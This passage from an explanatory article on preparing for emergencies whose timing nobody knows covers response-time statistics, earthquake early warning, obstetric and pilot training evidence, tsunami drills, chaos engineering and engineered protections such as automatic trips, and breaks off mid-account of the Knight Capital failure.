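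The source of the ranges is still the weak point. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (Jefferson, Coles and colleagues, 2024) bases its guidance on research, data and a structured survey of experts, so judgment still plays a part. Other researchers are collecting more measurements. For *Use of Time Distributions to Predict Operator Procedure Performance*, Park, Boring and colleagues (2024) timed students and professional operators on small steps, such as checking a reading or following an instruction, then used these times to simulate how long a virtual operator would take to complete a whole emergency procedure.

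### Where practice helps most

Response times are usually lopsided. Nobody can respond in less than zero minutes, but a few crews take three or four times as long as the typical one. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a normal distribution, often fits such data well, and it is the one that both the LaSalle team and HCR/ORE use. If m is the median required time and σ measures how much the times vary, the probability of being late is

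P(late) = 1 − Φ((ln available − ln m) / σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function from the formula for structural failure.

Suppose m is 10 minutes and σ is 0.6. The average required time is then about 12 minutes, because the slow crews raise it. If an emergency plan allows exactly 12 minutes, the crew will be late 38 percent of the time. To be late only once in 100 emergencies, the crew would need 40 minutes.

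Now suppose that drills cut the median to 6 minutes and leave σ as it was. Whether drills really speed people up in an emergency that nobody expects is a separate question, but even if they do, the benefit depends heavily on the time available:

| Time available | Late before the drills | Late after the drills |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3% | 0.4% |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 20% |
| 2 minutes | 99.6% | 97% |

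With 10 minutes to respond, the drills let the crew act in time in 30 more of every 100 emergencies. With 30 minutes or 2 minutes, the gain is only about 3. The gain is largest when the available time lies between the median response times before and after the drills, and it peaks at about 33 in 100 when the crew has just under 8 minutes.

Drills improve the chance of finishing in time only slightly at the shortest and longest warning times, for different reasons. A crew with 30 minutes would usually finish in time without drills. Drills still make lateness about nine times rarer, which may be well worth the trouble if being late means a meltdown. A crew with 2 minutes is nearly always late however much it practises. To be as reliable as the undrilled crew with 30 minutes, it would need a median response time of 40 seconds. Practice can't realistically cut a ten-minute job to 40 seconds,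 so the owner would do better to shorten the job or remove the need for people to do it.

Training can also make crews more alike, for instance by giving all of them the same checklist. If σ falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the median stays at 10 minutes, a crew with 30 minutes is late only 0.3 percent of the time, slightly less often than if training had cut the median to 6 minutes instead. But a crew with only 10 minutes is still late half the time. Plants with plenty of time should focus on their slowest crews, while those with barely enough should try to speed up the typical one.

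Uncertainty about the available time makes a late response more likely. If the 30 minutes is only a median, and the actual time varies with a σ of 0.4, the undrilled crew is late about 6 percent of the time instead of 3 percent.

### Earthquake early warning

Nobody knows when an earthquake will start, but people some distance away can get a few seconds' notice once it has. An earthquake sends out weak P-waves at about 6 km a second and more destructive S-waves at about 3.5 km a second. Sensors near the fault pick up the P-waves, a computer estimates how strong the shaking will be, and an alert goes out by phone, radio or siren. The alert travels almost instantly, so it can reach people before the S-waves do.

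Suppose an earthquake starts 10 km underground and the nearest sensors are 10 km from the epicentre, the point directly above it. The P-waves reach the sensors after 2.4 seconds. If the system then needs 4 seconds to analyse the signal and deliver the alert, the S-waves have travelled 22 km by the time the alert arrives. Everyone within about 20 km of the epicentre gets it too late. At 50 km, people get about 8 seconds of warning, at 100 km about 22 seconds, and at 300 km more than a minute.

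An earthquake's shaking is usually worst where the warning is shortest. More sensors and faster computers shrink the area that gets no warning but can't eliminate it.

Mexico City is unusually well placed to get earthquake warnings, because many of its dangerous earthquakes start hundreds of kilometres away, off the Pacific coast. They are dangerous even at that distance because the soft ground under the city amplifies the shaking. One such earthquake killed thousands of people there in 1985, and Mexico then built one of the first public warning systems. In September 2017 the city got more than a minute's warning of a magnitude 8.2 earthquake far to the south, which did little damage there. Less than two weeks later, a smaller earthquake struck only about 120 km away. Many residents felt the ground move before the sirens started or just as they did, and more than 200 people died in the city.

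An alert can also go out before the size of an earthquake is clear. When the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake began in 2011, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued a public alert about eight seconds after the first sensor detected it, and people in the nearest region had roughly 15 seconds or more before the strong shaking. But the fault kept breaking for a couple of minutes after the alert. The early estimates of the earthquake's size were much too low, so the first alert did not cover the Tokyo area, which also shook hard. A faster system would not have solved this, because an earthquake that will become enormous may look much like a smaller one in its first few seconds.

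Ten seconds is far too short to empty an office block, and someone who tries may be on the stairs when the shaking starts. It is enough for a surgeon to lift a scalpel away from a patient, or for most people to get under a table. Suppose getting under a table takes a median of 5 seconds, with σ again 0.6. With 8 seconds' warning, about 22 percent of people would be late, but only about 5 percent would be if practice cut the median to 3 seconds. So a warning that is too short for evacuation can still be in the middle range, where practice helps, for a smaller action.

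Some actions help even if there is no time to finish them. A train travelling at 270 km an hour that slows by one metre per second every second needs 75 seconds to stop. After 15 seconds it is still doing 216 km an hour, but it has lost 36 percent of its kinetic energy, so it will do less harm if it derails.

People can also gain time by acting on weaker evidence. The seismologist Sarah Minson and colleagues calculated in *The limits of earthquake early warning* (2018) how much warning would be possible if computers and networks caused no delay. Users who want an alert only when strong shaking is certain often have to wait until the earthquake has grown large, and by then the waves may have arrived. Those willing to act when only weak shaking seems likely get longer and more dependable warnings, but also many alerts that turn out not to matter. A railway that loses a few minutes by braking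 can tolerate those extra alerts, but a factory that needs a day to restart probably can't, so it will get less warning.

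## Do drills help when nobody knows the moment?

Practice makes the biggest difference when a crew has barely enough time, but only if the speed people gain in drills lasts until a real emergency. The emergency may come months later, in the middle of the night, and differ from the one they practised. Some of the best evidence on whether the speed lasts comes from maternity wards.

### Shoulder dystocia

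In shoulder dystocia, the baby's head comes out but a shoulder catches behind the mother's pubic bone. *Ochsner Obstetrics and Gynecology Simulation Program*, a review of training for birth emergencies, calls it unpredictable. Staff must immediately call for help and free the shoulder with set manoeuvres, while preparing to resuscitate the baby. They have roughly five minutes before brain damage from lack of oxygen becomes likely. If they pull too hard on the head, they can injure the brachial plexus, the nerves that control the arm. Doctors know several risk factors, but according to *Six-year incidence and some features of cases of brachial plexus injury*, none is reliable enough to identify which mothers should have a caesarean.

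Drills ought to work well for shoulder dystocia, because the cue is clear and the remedy is familiar, even though nobody knows when it will happen. In 2000 Southmead Hospital in Bristol, which handles about 6,000 births a year, started a one-day emergency course for all its maternity staff, including half an hour of practice on shoulder dystocia. The obstetrician Tim Draycott and colleagues compared the hospital's records from before and after the course was introduced in *Improving neonatal outcome through practical shoulder dystocia training* (2008). Joanna Crofts and colleagues added a third period to the comparison in *Prevention of brachial plexus injury* (2016).

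| | 1996–99 (before) | 2001–04 | 2009–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births with shoulder dystocia | 324 | 262 | 562 |
| Staff used a recognised manoeuvre | 46% | 92% | 99.8% |
| Babies with a brachial plexus injury | 24 (7.4%) | 6 (2.3%) | 7 (1.3%) |
| Injuries per 10,000 births | 15 | 5 | 4 |

Before the course, staff used no recognised manoeuvre in more than half of the cases. Use of the simplest one, pulling the mother's knees up towards her chest, rose from 29 to 87 percent of cases in the first years of training. In the last period studied, no baby had an injury that lasted more than a year.

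The percentages in the third row are a little misleading. Staff recorded shoulder dystocia in about 2 percent of births in the first two periods but in 3.3 percent in the last. People who have trained for an emergency probably notice and record more of the mild cases. These rarely injure the baby, so recording more of them lowers the injury rate per case even if nobody gets better at deliveries. The last row avoids this problem because it is based on all births. It shows a large early gain that lasted, and little further improvement.

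Other hospitals have the same problem. *Impact of Introducing PROMPT on Permanent Brachial Plexus Injury and Tears III°/IV°* reports that recorded cases in Hanover nearly doubled after training. Injuries fell from 7 in 48 cases to 1 in 23, which could easily be chance. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that in Helsinki the share of cases ending in permanent injury fell from 43.5 to 6 percent. A starting figure that high suggests the staff had been recording only the worst cases. *Effects of shoulder dystocia training on the incidence of brachial plexus injury* reports that the injury rate fell from 30 to 11 percent. Hospitals don't all mean the same thing by shoulder dystocia, so their rates per case are hard to compare.

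### The Scottish trial

A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the course from that of everything else that changed. At Southmead, the caesarean rate was higher after training began, as the news service 2 Minute Medicine points out. And a hospital that invents a course is likely to teach it unusually well. *THISTLE*, the protocol of a Scottish trial, therefore calls for a randomised test outside the enthusiastic hospitals that pioneered the training. Twelve large maternity units sent small teams to learn how to teach the course, and the units started it in random order. Those still waiting to start served as a comparison.

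The trial counted full-term babies who scored below 7 five minutes after birth on the Apgar scale, which rates a newborn's condition from 0 to 10. Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues report in *Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland* (2019) that 1.32 percent of babies scored this low before the training and 1.59 percent afterwards, among about 87,000 births. After the researchers adjusted for a trend over time, the odds of a low score were 21 percent lower in units scheduled to have started the training, but the margin of error just included no effect. Some units had started early or late, and two never ran the course. The benefit disappeared when the researchers used the actual starting dates instead of the scheduled ones.

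In *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)*, Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues (2025) think the units taught the course badly. Some left out core parts, and several programmes had no session on shoulder dystocia. The units probably also trained a smaller share of their staff than successful hospitals, which had reached about 90 percent. This is plausible, but the reviewers use the course at their own hospital, and people can explain away almost any failure of a course by blaming how it was taught.

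The trial also used a different measure, low Apgar scores, which have many causes besides shoulder dystocia, so it could have missed a large fall in arm injuries. But low scores had roughly halved at Southmead after training, and there was no similar fall in the Scottish units.

A Dutch randomised trial supports the narrower claim. Injuries to babies from shoulder dystocia halved after team training, although the margin of error was wide and overall birth complications did not fall. In a model based on that trial, the benefit faded after about three months without a refresher. Papageorgiou and colleagues also report a Cochrane review of 11 trials on various medical emergencies, which found low-certainty evidence that interactive training may make little or no difference to survival.

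The share of staff who have trained matters because nobody can choose who will be on duty. Suppose a delivery needs four people who all know their part. If 90 percent of the staff have trained, the chance that four random staff members have all trained is 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. If half have trained, the chance is 6 percent.

Practising a specific response to a specific emergency probably does prevent injuries, even if nobody knows when the emergency will come. But it seems to work only if nearly everyone practises repeatedly. Giving a hospital a course is much easier, but there is little evidence that this alone helps.

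### Pilots who know what is coming

Shoulder dystocia looks much the same each time, but many other emergencies don't. Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. They used emergencies that every airline pilot practises, such as a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 responded correctly when the emergency came in the form they knew from training, but that they often struggled or made critical errors when it came in an unfamiliar form.

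In a predictable drill, the pilot knows that an engine is about to fail, so he practises the response but not the diagnosis. Geven thinks recognising an emergency in its many forms is a separate skill that people have to learn. Nobody can rehearse all of those forms. Pilots mostly practise abandoning a take-off because of an engine failure, but according to Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2*, a tyre failure at high speed is four times as likely.

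Pilots also rarely feel shocked in a drill they expect. Researchers distinguish startle from surprise. Startle is the body's automatic reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a bang. Surprise is the mismatch between what a person expected and what is happening. It can occur without a bang, and it may last until the person finds an explanation that fits. A strong startle can impair thinking for up to 30 seconds, according to research cited by a speaker named Gillen at a Flight Safety Foundation event. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that people may drop well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind.

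*Problem Solving/Decision Making and Procedures for Unexpected Events* (Pruchnicki, Key and Rao, 2019) describes a crash in LaGrange, Georgia. The pilot of a small aircraft was surprised to see another plane towing a glider on a crossing runway. He pulled so hard on the controls that his aircraft stalled and crashed, killing everyone on board. The pilots of the glider and the tow plane both said afterwards that he hadn't needed to do anything to avoid them.

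The Dutch researcher Annemarie Landman found that pilots followed the stall recovery procedure less well when the stall surprised them. She told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that skills learned only in predictable training may be "brittle" in an emergency.

Her team then tested a remedy with twenty airline pilots, who each flew 14 practice runs in a simulator that behaved like a light twin-engined aircraft. An engine or the rudder failed in every run. Half the pilots knew in advance what would fail and practised one type of failure at a time. The others at first knew only that something would go wrong, and the type, timing and side of the failure varied.

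Later both groups faced a combination of failures that neither had practised. One engine slowly lost power during take-off, and then the rudder lost most of its effect. To land safely, the pilots had to realise that the working engine could roll the aircraft over at low speed, and either keep their speed up or use very little power. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway. Only two of the other ten did, and four of that group lost control in the air.

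During practice, the pilots with varied training took longer to identify the failures, so an instructor who judged the two programmes by drill performance might have chosen the worse one. However, the groups were tiny, and because the test came soon after about half an hour of practice, we don't know how long the advantage lasts.

### Air France 447 and Qantas 32

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The aircraft was flying normally, and the pilots needed only to keep its attitude and engine power roughly as they were until the readings came back, which took about a minute. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for nearly a minute. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four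 and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board.

These pilots had practised for stalls, but mainly at low altitude, where the exercise was to apply full power and lose as little height as possible. At 35,000 feet the engines have little power to spare, and a pilot has to push the nose down and lose a lot of height to recover.

In November 2010, an engine exploded on Qantas flight 32 four minutes after take-off from Singapore, but everyone survived. The explosion affected 21 of the aircraft's 22 systems, and within minutes the computer showed the crew more than 100 checklists, according to Shorrock's editorial *Surprises, Fast and Slow*. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, tested at a safe height whether he could still control the damaged aircraft at landing speed. Neither Airbus nor the airline had this check in its manuals, but he had learned it in the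 air force, where pilots use it after a collision or an attack.

The Qantas crew had more than an hour and a half, and there happened to be five pilots in the cockpit. The Air France crew had two pilots at first, because the captain was resting, and they put the aircraft into a stall in about a minute. The Qantas crew would also have failed if they had needed to understand all 100 messages in one minute, so we can't conclude from the outcomes that one crew could handle surprise and the other couldn't.

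A fairer comparison is with other crews who met the same problem as Air France 447. Cranfield University's *How do pilots prepare for complex flight safety events?* mentions that French investigators examined 13 of them. All of them landed safely, although their training can't have been very different. So most crews with ordinary training survive this failure, and we can't tell from one crash how many more would survive with better training.

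### The schools of Kamaishi

The most famous success of disaster drills comes from Kamaishi, a city on Japan's north-east coast. In the years before the 2011 tsunami, the engineer Toshitaka Katada worked with its schools to teach pupils not to trust the official hazard map, to do their best in whatever conditions they met, and to run first without waiting for others. A secondary school and a neighbouring primary school in the Unosumai district also practised evacuating together, with the older pupils helping the younger ones.

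Both schools were outside the danger zone on the map. After the earthquake on 11 March, the secondary pupils ran for higher ground. The primary pupils had gathered on an upper floor, but they came down and followed when they saw the older ones running. At the agreed meeting place, people noticed that a cliff was crumbling, so everyone moved up to a second site, then higher still as the water came. The tsunami flooded both schools and the first meeting place. Nearly 600 pupils from the two schools survived.

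The pupils had rehearsed going only as far as the first meeting place, but they went further. They had learned a rule that still applied when the plan was inadequate. Accounts differ on how much the pupils decided themselves and how much their teachers told them to do.

Of almost 3,000 primary and secondary pupils in the city, five died, none of them in a school's care at the time. More than 1,000 of the city's roughly 40,000 residents died or went missing. The death rate among pupils was about 15 times lower, but drills can't account for all of the difference. Children run faster than the elderly, who die in large numbers in tsunamis, and the earthquake struck in the afternoon when many pupils were with their teachers. Most other schools along the coast also got the pupils in their care to safety, usually without Katada's help.

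The worst exception was Okawa primary school in Ishinomaki, also outside the mapped danger zone. Teachers kept the pupils in the playground for most of the 50 minutes before the water arrived, although there was a hill next to the school. Seventy-four pupils and ten staff died. The school's emergency manual named no specific place to go in a tsunami. The comparison makes it more plausible that preparation mattered in Kamaishi, but people have picked out both cases because their outcomes were extreme. Kamaishi shows that children with this training can save themselves from a tsunami larger than planners expected, but not how many of them would have died without it.

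Another drill in Unosumai led to many deaths. On 3 March, eight days before the tsunami, residents practised evacuating to the local disaster prevention centre, which was not an official tsunami refuge. Organisers used it because the official refuge was further away and uphill, and they wanted more people to take part. On the day of the tsunami, many residents went to the centre again. Water filled the building almost to the ceiling of the upper floor and killed well over 100 people.

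### Should drills be announced?

An announced drill can teach people the steps and show whether they know them, but it can't show whether they would notice an emergency or whether the right people and equipment would be there on a normal day. If a team takes six minutes in a drill it expects, but in a real emergency would need three more to realise that something was wrong and find a missing key, a plan based on the six minutes allows too little time.

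Hospitals sometimes stage emergencies on working wards without telling the staff beforehand. *Ward-based in situ simulation* describes 14 such sessions with 75 staff at Stepping Hill Hospital in England (2024), which were also meant to reveal hidden dangers to patients. But people learn the steps more easily when they aren't also trying to work out what is happening, so it makes sense to announce the first drills and make later ones less predictable. Casner makes a similar recommendation, to vary the drills and sometimes take people by surprise.

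Frequent surprise drills can teach people that an alarm is probably not real. If a building has four unannounced fire drills a year and one real fire every 20 years, only one alarm in 81 is for a fire, so someone who finishes an email before leaving will nearly always come to no harm.

People can also mistake a surprise drill for a real emergency. On 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency ran a surprise missile drill during a shift change. The recorded message began and ended with the word "exercise", but it also contained the sentence "This is not a drill". One employee thought the attack was real and sent a warning of an incoming missile to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.

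### Breaking computers on purpose

Some software companies practise on the systems their customers are using. Around 2010, Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey, which switches off its servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to deal with any problem. The engineers know that servers will fail, but not which ones or when. Engineers call the broader practice chaos engineering.

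The engineers first choose a measure of normal service, such as how many customers start a video each second. They predict that it will stay steady if a certain part fails. Then they make that part fail for a small group of customers and compare them with a similar group. If the service gets noticeably worse, they stop the experiment, having found a weakness at a time they chose.

In September 2014, Amazon restarted many of the machines it rents to other companies, at short notice, to fix a security flaw. Netflix reported that this affected 218 of its roughly 2,700 database servers and that 22 did not come back, but that its service had no downtime. Netflix had already been switching off database servers at random. This is a company's own account of its success, but it is still good evidence that the preparation helped in a failure whose cause and date nobody at Netflix had chosen.

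However, these drills mostly improved the software. When a random shutdown revealed a weakness, engineers changed the system so that it would recover by itself next time. Chaos engineering often uses drills in this way, to replace human response with automatic protection. Other exercises concentrate on people. Google, for instance, has pretended that an earthquake had cut off its California headquarters, to see whether staff elsewhere could manage alone.

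The method works only where a failure does little harm and can be reversed. The American hospital that lost its computers for 67 hours could have discovered its forgotten software modules by restarting the system on a quiet night, but the repair might still have taken 67 hours. No one can safely practise by disabling the cooling on a real reactor. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test for which the operators had disabled some of its protection.

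### The harm that drills do

Some drills injure or kill people. In 2001, Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents with ships' lifeboats and found that they had killed 12 seafarers and injured 87 in about ten years. These accidents happened to trained crews during drills and maintenance. Lowering a heavy boat is dangerous even in a calm harbour, and the release hooks were complicated and could open too early. International guidance now recommends lowering the boat empty first, which still tests the equipment.

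Drills can also frighten people, especially if they believe the emergency is real. American schools have staged mock attacks by gunmen, sometimes with actors and fake blood. In a 2021 study, Mai ElSherief and colleagues compared social media posts connected with 114 schools in the 90 days before and after such drills. They found about 40 percent more signs of stress, anxiety and depression afterwards. Posts are a crude measure of mental health, but schools can teach pupils how to lock a door without simulating an attack.

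Drills can do harm by teaching a habit that fits only the rehearsed case. In November 2001, an American Airlines Airbus flew into another aircraft's wake shortly after leaving New York. The co-pilot pushed the rudder pedals hard from side to side until the tail fin broke off, and 265 people died. The NTSB blamed his unnecessary rudder movements, but it also listed the design of the rudder controls and the airline's training as contributing factors. The airline had taught pilots how to recover if something rolled their aircraft onto its side. In one simulator exercise, a wake rolled a large airliner much further than a real wake would, and the pilot's controls had no effect at first. A pilot could easily learn from this that wakes are extremely dangerous and require a strong reaction.

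This training was a sincere attempt to prepare pilots for a surprise. It probably did harm because the simulator did not accurately reproduce how the aircraft behaves, and people who practise with an inaccurate model get better at acting on its errors.

### What carries over to an unrehearsed accident

Varied practice helped Landman's pilots with a new problem, but that problem involved the same principle as the practice runs, that a plane with uneven engine power gets harder to control as it slows down. Her team also gave both groups a problem unrelated to their practice, in which the speed indicator gradually began to read too low after take-off. Both groups took around two minutes on average to identify it, with no significant difference. So the training seems to have taught the pilots about uneven power, but there is no sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general. With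 ten pilots in each group, though, the test could have missed a modest effect.

De Crespigny's check was taught by the air force for battle damage, but it works whatever the cause for a similar reason, because the pilot only needs to know how the aircraft behaves now. Drills that teach people to handle an effect therefore prepare them for more accidents than drills built around a single cause.

EUROCONTROL's *Handling Surprises* (2022) has a less dramatic example. In 1999, when the war in Kosovo had forced civilian flights into less airspace, the computer that processed flight plans for Romania's controllers crashed because somebody had entered a route with ten points and it could handle only nine. Nobody had prepared for this, but the staff called in colleagues from home to write out the flight details on paper strips. The controllers still knew how to work on paper, so they were able to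 use the strips until about midday the next day.

Some habits of teamwork may also be useful in almost any emergency. In a study that Papageorgiou and colleagues describe, 19 maternity teams treated an actor or mannequin with eclampsia, a dangerous seizure in pregnancy. The teams that gave the right drug sooner had also said aloud sooner that this was an emergency, and their members more often confirmed that they had heard an instruction and carried it out. Tests of individual knowledge and manual skill did not predict how fast the teams were. This is a correlation in a simulation, and good teams may simply both communicate well and act quickly. But these habits are easy to practise and don't depend on knowing what will go wrong.

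Many airlines and hospitals also want to train people to be adaptable. Pruchnicki and colleagues reviewed about 400 texts on the subject and concluded that researchers still lack a good way to measure this kind of resilience. Until they have one, nobody can test whether such training works, so a safety manager with a limited budget should spend it on varied practice of the emergencies and effects that people can already name.

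## What protects people when there is no time to respond?

A crew that has two minutes to do a ten-minute job needs protections that are already in place. Engineers can make the hazard smaller, put distance or a wall between it and people, or install a machine that reacts faster than anyone could.

### Keeping less of the hazard

In 1974 a cloud of hot cyclohexane escaped from a chemical plant at Flixborough in England and exploded, killing 28 people. The plant held a lot of cyclohexane because only about 6 percent of it reacted on each pass through the reactors, and the rest had to go through again. In a 1978 article titled "What you don't have, can't leak", the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued that designers should look for processes that need smaller amounts of dangerous material. This approach became known as inherently safer design.

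Designers can use less of a dangerous material, replace it with a safer one or keep it under milder conditions. The gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984 was methyl isocyanate, which the plant made to produce a pesticide and stored by the tonne. Kletz pointed out that storing it was convenient but not essential. The plant could have used the gas as fast as it made it, or made the same pesticide by a route that avoided it.

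Ammonia shows what milder conditions can do. It boils at −33°C, so a plant has to keep the liquid either cold or under pressure. If a pressurised tank at 25°C bursts, the liquid cools by 58°C as it boils, and the share that turns to gas at once is roughly its heat capacity times that drop, divided by the heat needed to evaporate it:

4.7 × 58 / 1,370 ≈ 0.20

The violent boiling also throws much of the remaining liquid into the air as fine drops. Liquid stored at −33°C spreads over the ground and evaporates more slowly, so people nearby have longer to get away. But a cold tank, unlike a pressurised one, needs a working refrigerator.

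Changes like these can also move a risk elsewhere. A factory that keeps a tenth as much chlorine may need ten times as many deliveries, each of which involves driving through a town and connecting a hose.

### Distance and containment

The distance at which an explosion does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the quantity of explosive. If houses must be 1,000 metres from a store of 80 tonnes, they can be 500 metres from a store of 10 tonnes, and the endangered area is a quarter as large.

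An owner might therefore split the 80 tonnes into eight stores, far enough apart that one can't set off another. This makes the worst accident much smaller. But if each small store is as likely to explode as the large one was, there will be eight times as many explosions, each endangering a quarter of the area, so the average damage doubles. Splitting the store is clearly better if all the houses are outside the smaller circles, or if a smaller store is much less likely to explode.

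The distance between people and a hazard can also shrink over the years. By the time an ammonium nitrate explosion killed 15 people in West, Texas, in 2013, the town had built schools, apartments and a nursing home close to the fertiliser depot.

Where distance isn't practical, a strong wall may protect people instead. About ten hours into the Three Mile Island accident, hydrogen from the damaged core burned inside the containment building, and the pressure jumped to about 28 pounds per square inch. Operators noticed the jump but at first blamed an electrical fault. The building held anyway, because its designers had allowed for about 60 pounds per square inch. However, pumps had moved some radioactive water through open pipes into a neighbouring building. Every containment has openings for pipes, cables and doors, and equipment or people have to close them.

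### Buildings that survive the loss of a part

On 16 May 1968 a tenant on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a new tower block in east London, lit a match to make tea and ignited leaking gas. The explosion was weak enough for her to survive, but it pushed out the concrete panels that held up the floors above. Those floors fell and broke the ones below, until a whole corner of the 22-storey tower had collapsed, killing four people.

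Engineers call this disproportionate collapse, in which a small, local failure spreads until it brings down all or much of the building. Britain soon changed its rules for taller buildings. In one approach, designers remove each supporting column or wall from their calculations in turn and show that only a limited area would fall. If they can't show this for a particular column or wall, they make it strong enough to withstand a pressure of 34 kilopascals, a figure based on Ronan Point.

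Removing a column is hard on the beams above it. If columns stand 6 metres apart and one disappears, the beams have to span 12 metres, and the bending in them grows with the square of the span, to four times what it was. Making every beam four times as strong would be very expensive. Designers can instead let the beams sag and hang like a rope between the remaining columns. For a load P at the place where the column used to be, beams of length L and a sag of d, the pull along each beam is about

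T = P × L / (2d)

With L = 6 metres and d = 0.6 metres, the pull is five times the load, and the joints have to withstand it while rotating about six degrees. This requires ductile steel because a brittle joint would snap long before the beam sagged that far.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) spent nearly a decade studying such joints. In one simulation, its researchers removed the middle of three columns and pressed down above the gap until the connections broke, and they repeated many of these scenarios with real structures. NIST's *New Building Standard Paves the Way for Collapse-Resistant Structures* describes the resulting 2023 standard, the first American national standard on disproportionate collapse. Experts had long disagreed about whether the country needed one, because such collapses are rare. The 1995 bombing in Oklahoma City, which destroyed three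 columns and brought down nearly half of a federal building, helped change their minds. The standard is voluntary unless a state or city adopts it.

A designer who checks that a building would stand with a column missing doesn't need to know whether a bomb, a lorry or a gas leak would remove it. But the method assumes that the initial damage is small. Tying a structure together can also let a falling section drag down its neighbours, so designers of some long bridges include joints that are meant to break.

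### Tsunami refuges

Some coastal towns are so far from high ground that people can't reach it before a tsunami arrives. Suppose the wave arrives 25 minutes after the earthquake and the nearest hill is 3 kilometres away. At 1.2 metres a second, the walk takes 42 minutes. A refuge 1 kilometre away takes 14 minutes to reach, which leaves people 11 minutes to realise what is happening and set off. They still have to respond, but the refuge makes the walk short enough that they can reach safety in time.

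The building then has to survive the wave. Chock (2017), in *Tsunami Design Target Reliabilities*, explains the requirements that an American design standard introduced in 2016 for Alaska, Washington, Oregon, California and Hawaii. Engineers design for a tsunami with a 2 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or about one in 2,475 years on average. The force of the water on a column is

F = ½ × ρ × C × b × h × u²

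where ρ is the density of the water, C a drag coefficient, b the width of the column and any debris caught on it, h the depth and u the speed. For water 5 metres deep moving at 7 metres a second, a width of 1 metre, a density of 1,100 kg per cubic metre and C = 2, the force is about 270 kilonewtons, or the weight of 27 tonnes.

Deeper water usually moves faster too, so the force grows with roughly the square of the depth. For a refuge, engineers add 30 percent to the expected depth and another 25 percent to the force, and the design load becomes

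1.3² × 1.25 ≈ 2.1

times that of an ordinary building. Chock ran up to 250 million simulated cases to see what this achieves. If the design tsunami strikes, a typical outer column of a refuge has less than a 1 percent chance of failing, compared with 7.5 percent for an ordinary building designed to the same standard. These figures are for one column, and a well-tied building may survive losing one. But they depend on the estimate of the wave, and if that is far too low, every column is in trouble at once.

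A tsunami refuge needs to be high as well as strong. The disaster prevention centre in Unosumai stayed standing in the 2011 tsunami but was too low to protect the people inside. American rules require the refuge floor to be at least 3 metres above a water level that includes a 30 percent margin.

### Automatic trips

If a sensor can detect a cue that people would be too slow to act on, engineers can install a trip, which automatically shuts equipment down. A trip has a sensor, logic that compares the reading with a limit, and an actuator such as a valve or switch. If any of the three fails, the trip fails. Engineers rate a trip by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work when needed.

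A trip does nothing most of the time, so its faults tend to stay hidden until somebody tests it. Suppose a trip develops such a fault once in 50 years on average, a rate of λ = 0.02 a year, and a technician tests and repairs it every T = 1 year. On average the fault begins halfway between two tests and stays hidden for six months, so the probability of failure on demand is

λT / 2 = 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01

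Testing twice as often would halve this, though technicians sometimes leave equipment in the wrong state after a test. That is probably why the backup valves at Three Mile Island were closed.

The owner could instead install a second, identical trip, so that either one can shut the plant down. If their faults are independent, the probability that both have failed, averaged over the year between tests, is

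(λT)² / 3 ≈ 0.00013

or about 1 in 7,500. The second trip seems to have made the plant 75 times safer.

But identical trips can share a bad batch of parts, a flooded cabinet or a technician who adjusts both of them wrongly. Suppose one fault in ten disables both. The probability becomes

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.02)² / 3 ≈ 0.0011

or about 1 in 900. The second trip has made the plant only nine times safer, and common causes now account for about 90 percent of the remaining probability. A third identical trip would improve the figure only to about 1 in 1,000. The owner would do better to replace the second trip with a different make that measures something else and has its own technician. If that cut the shared faults to one in 50, the figure would be about 1 in 3,000 with just two trips.

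Trips also shut plants down for no reason. If each one gives a false signal every ten years, the arrangements compare like this:

| Arrangement | Fails when needed, if faults are independent | Fails when needed, if one fault in ten is shared | False shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trip | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | One in 10 years |
| Two, either can act | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 900 | One in 5 years |
| Two, both must agree | 1 in 50 | 1 in 53 | Very rare |
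| Three, any two must agree | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 760 | Very rare |

When shared faults are taken into account, requiring two out of three trips to agree before a shutdown reduces protection only slightly and avoids nearly all false shutdowns, though a shared cause could still produce a false signal on several trips at once. At $50 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt power station that takes two days to restart loses $2.4 million in sales with each false shutdown. False shutdowns are also dangerous, because starting up is often a risky stage and staff who have lived through many of them may be tempted to disconnect the trip.

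### Software that fails everywhere at once

Software doesn't wear out, so inspectors have no gradual damage to look for. A fault is there from the day somebody writes it, but it does harm only when a particular input arrives. A backup running the same program has the same faults, so it adds no protection against them. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, had two navigation units running the same program. A number grew too large for the program to handle, and the backup unit shut down. The main unit shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second later, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight.

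Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012 it was preparing for a new programme for small investors on the New York Stock Exchange. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent out orders. Nobody checked his work. The eighth server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a marker in the new orders switched it on by mistake. The function was meant to stop buying or selling once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted how much had been filled, without retesting the rest.

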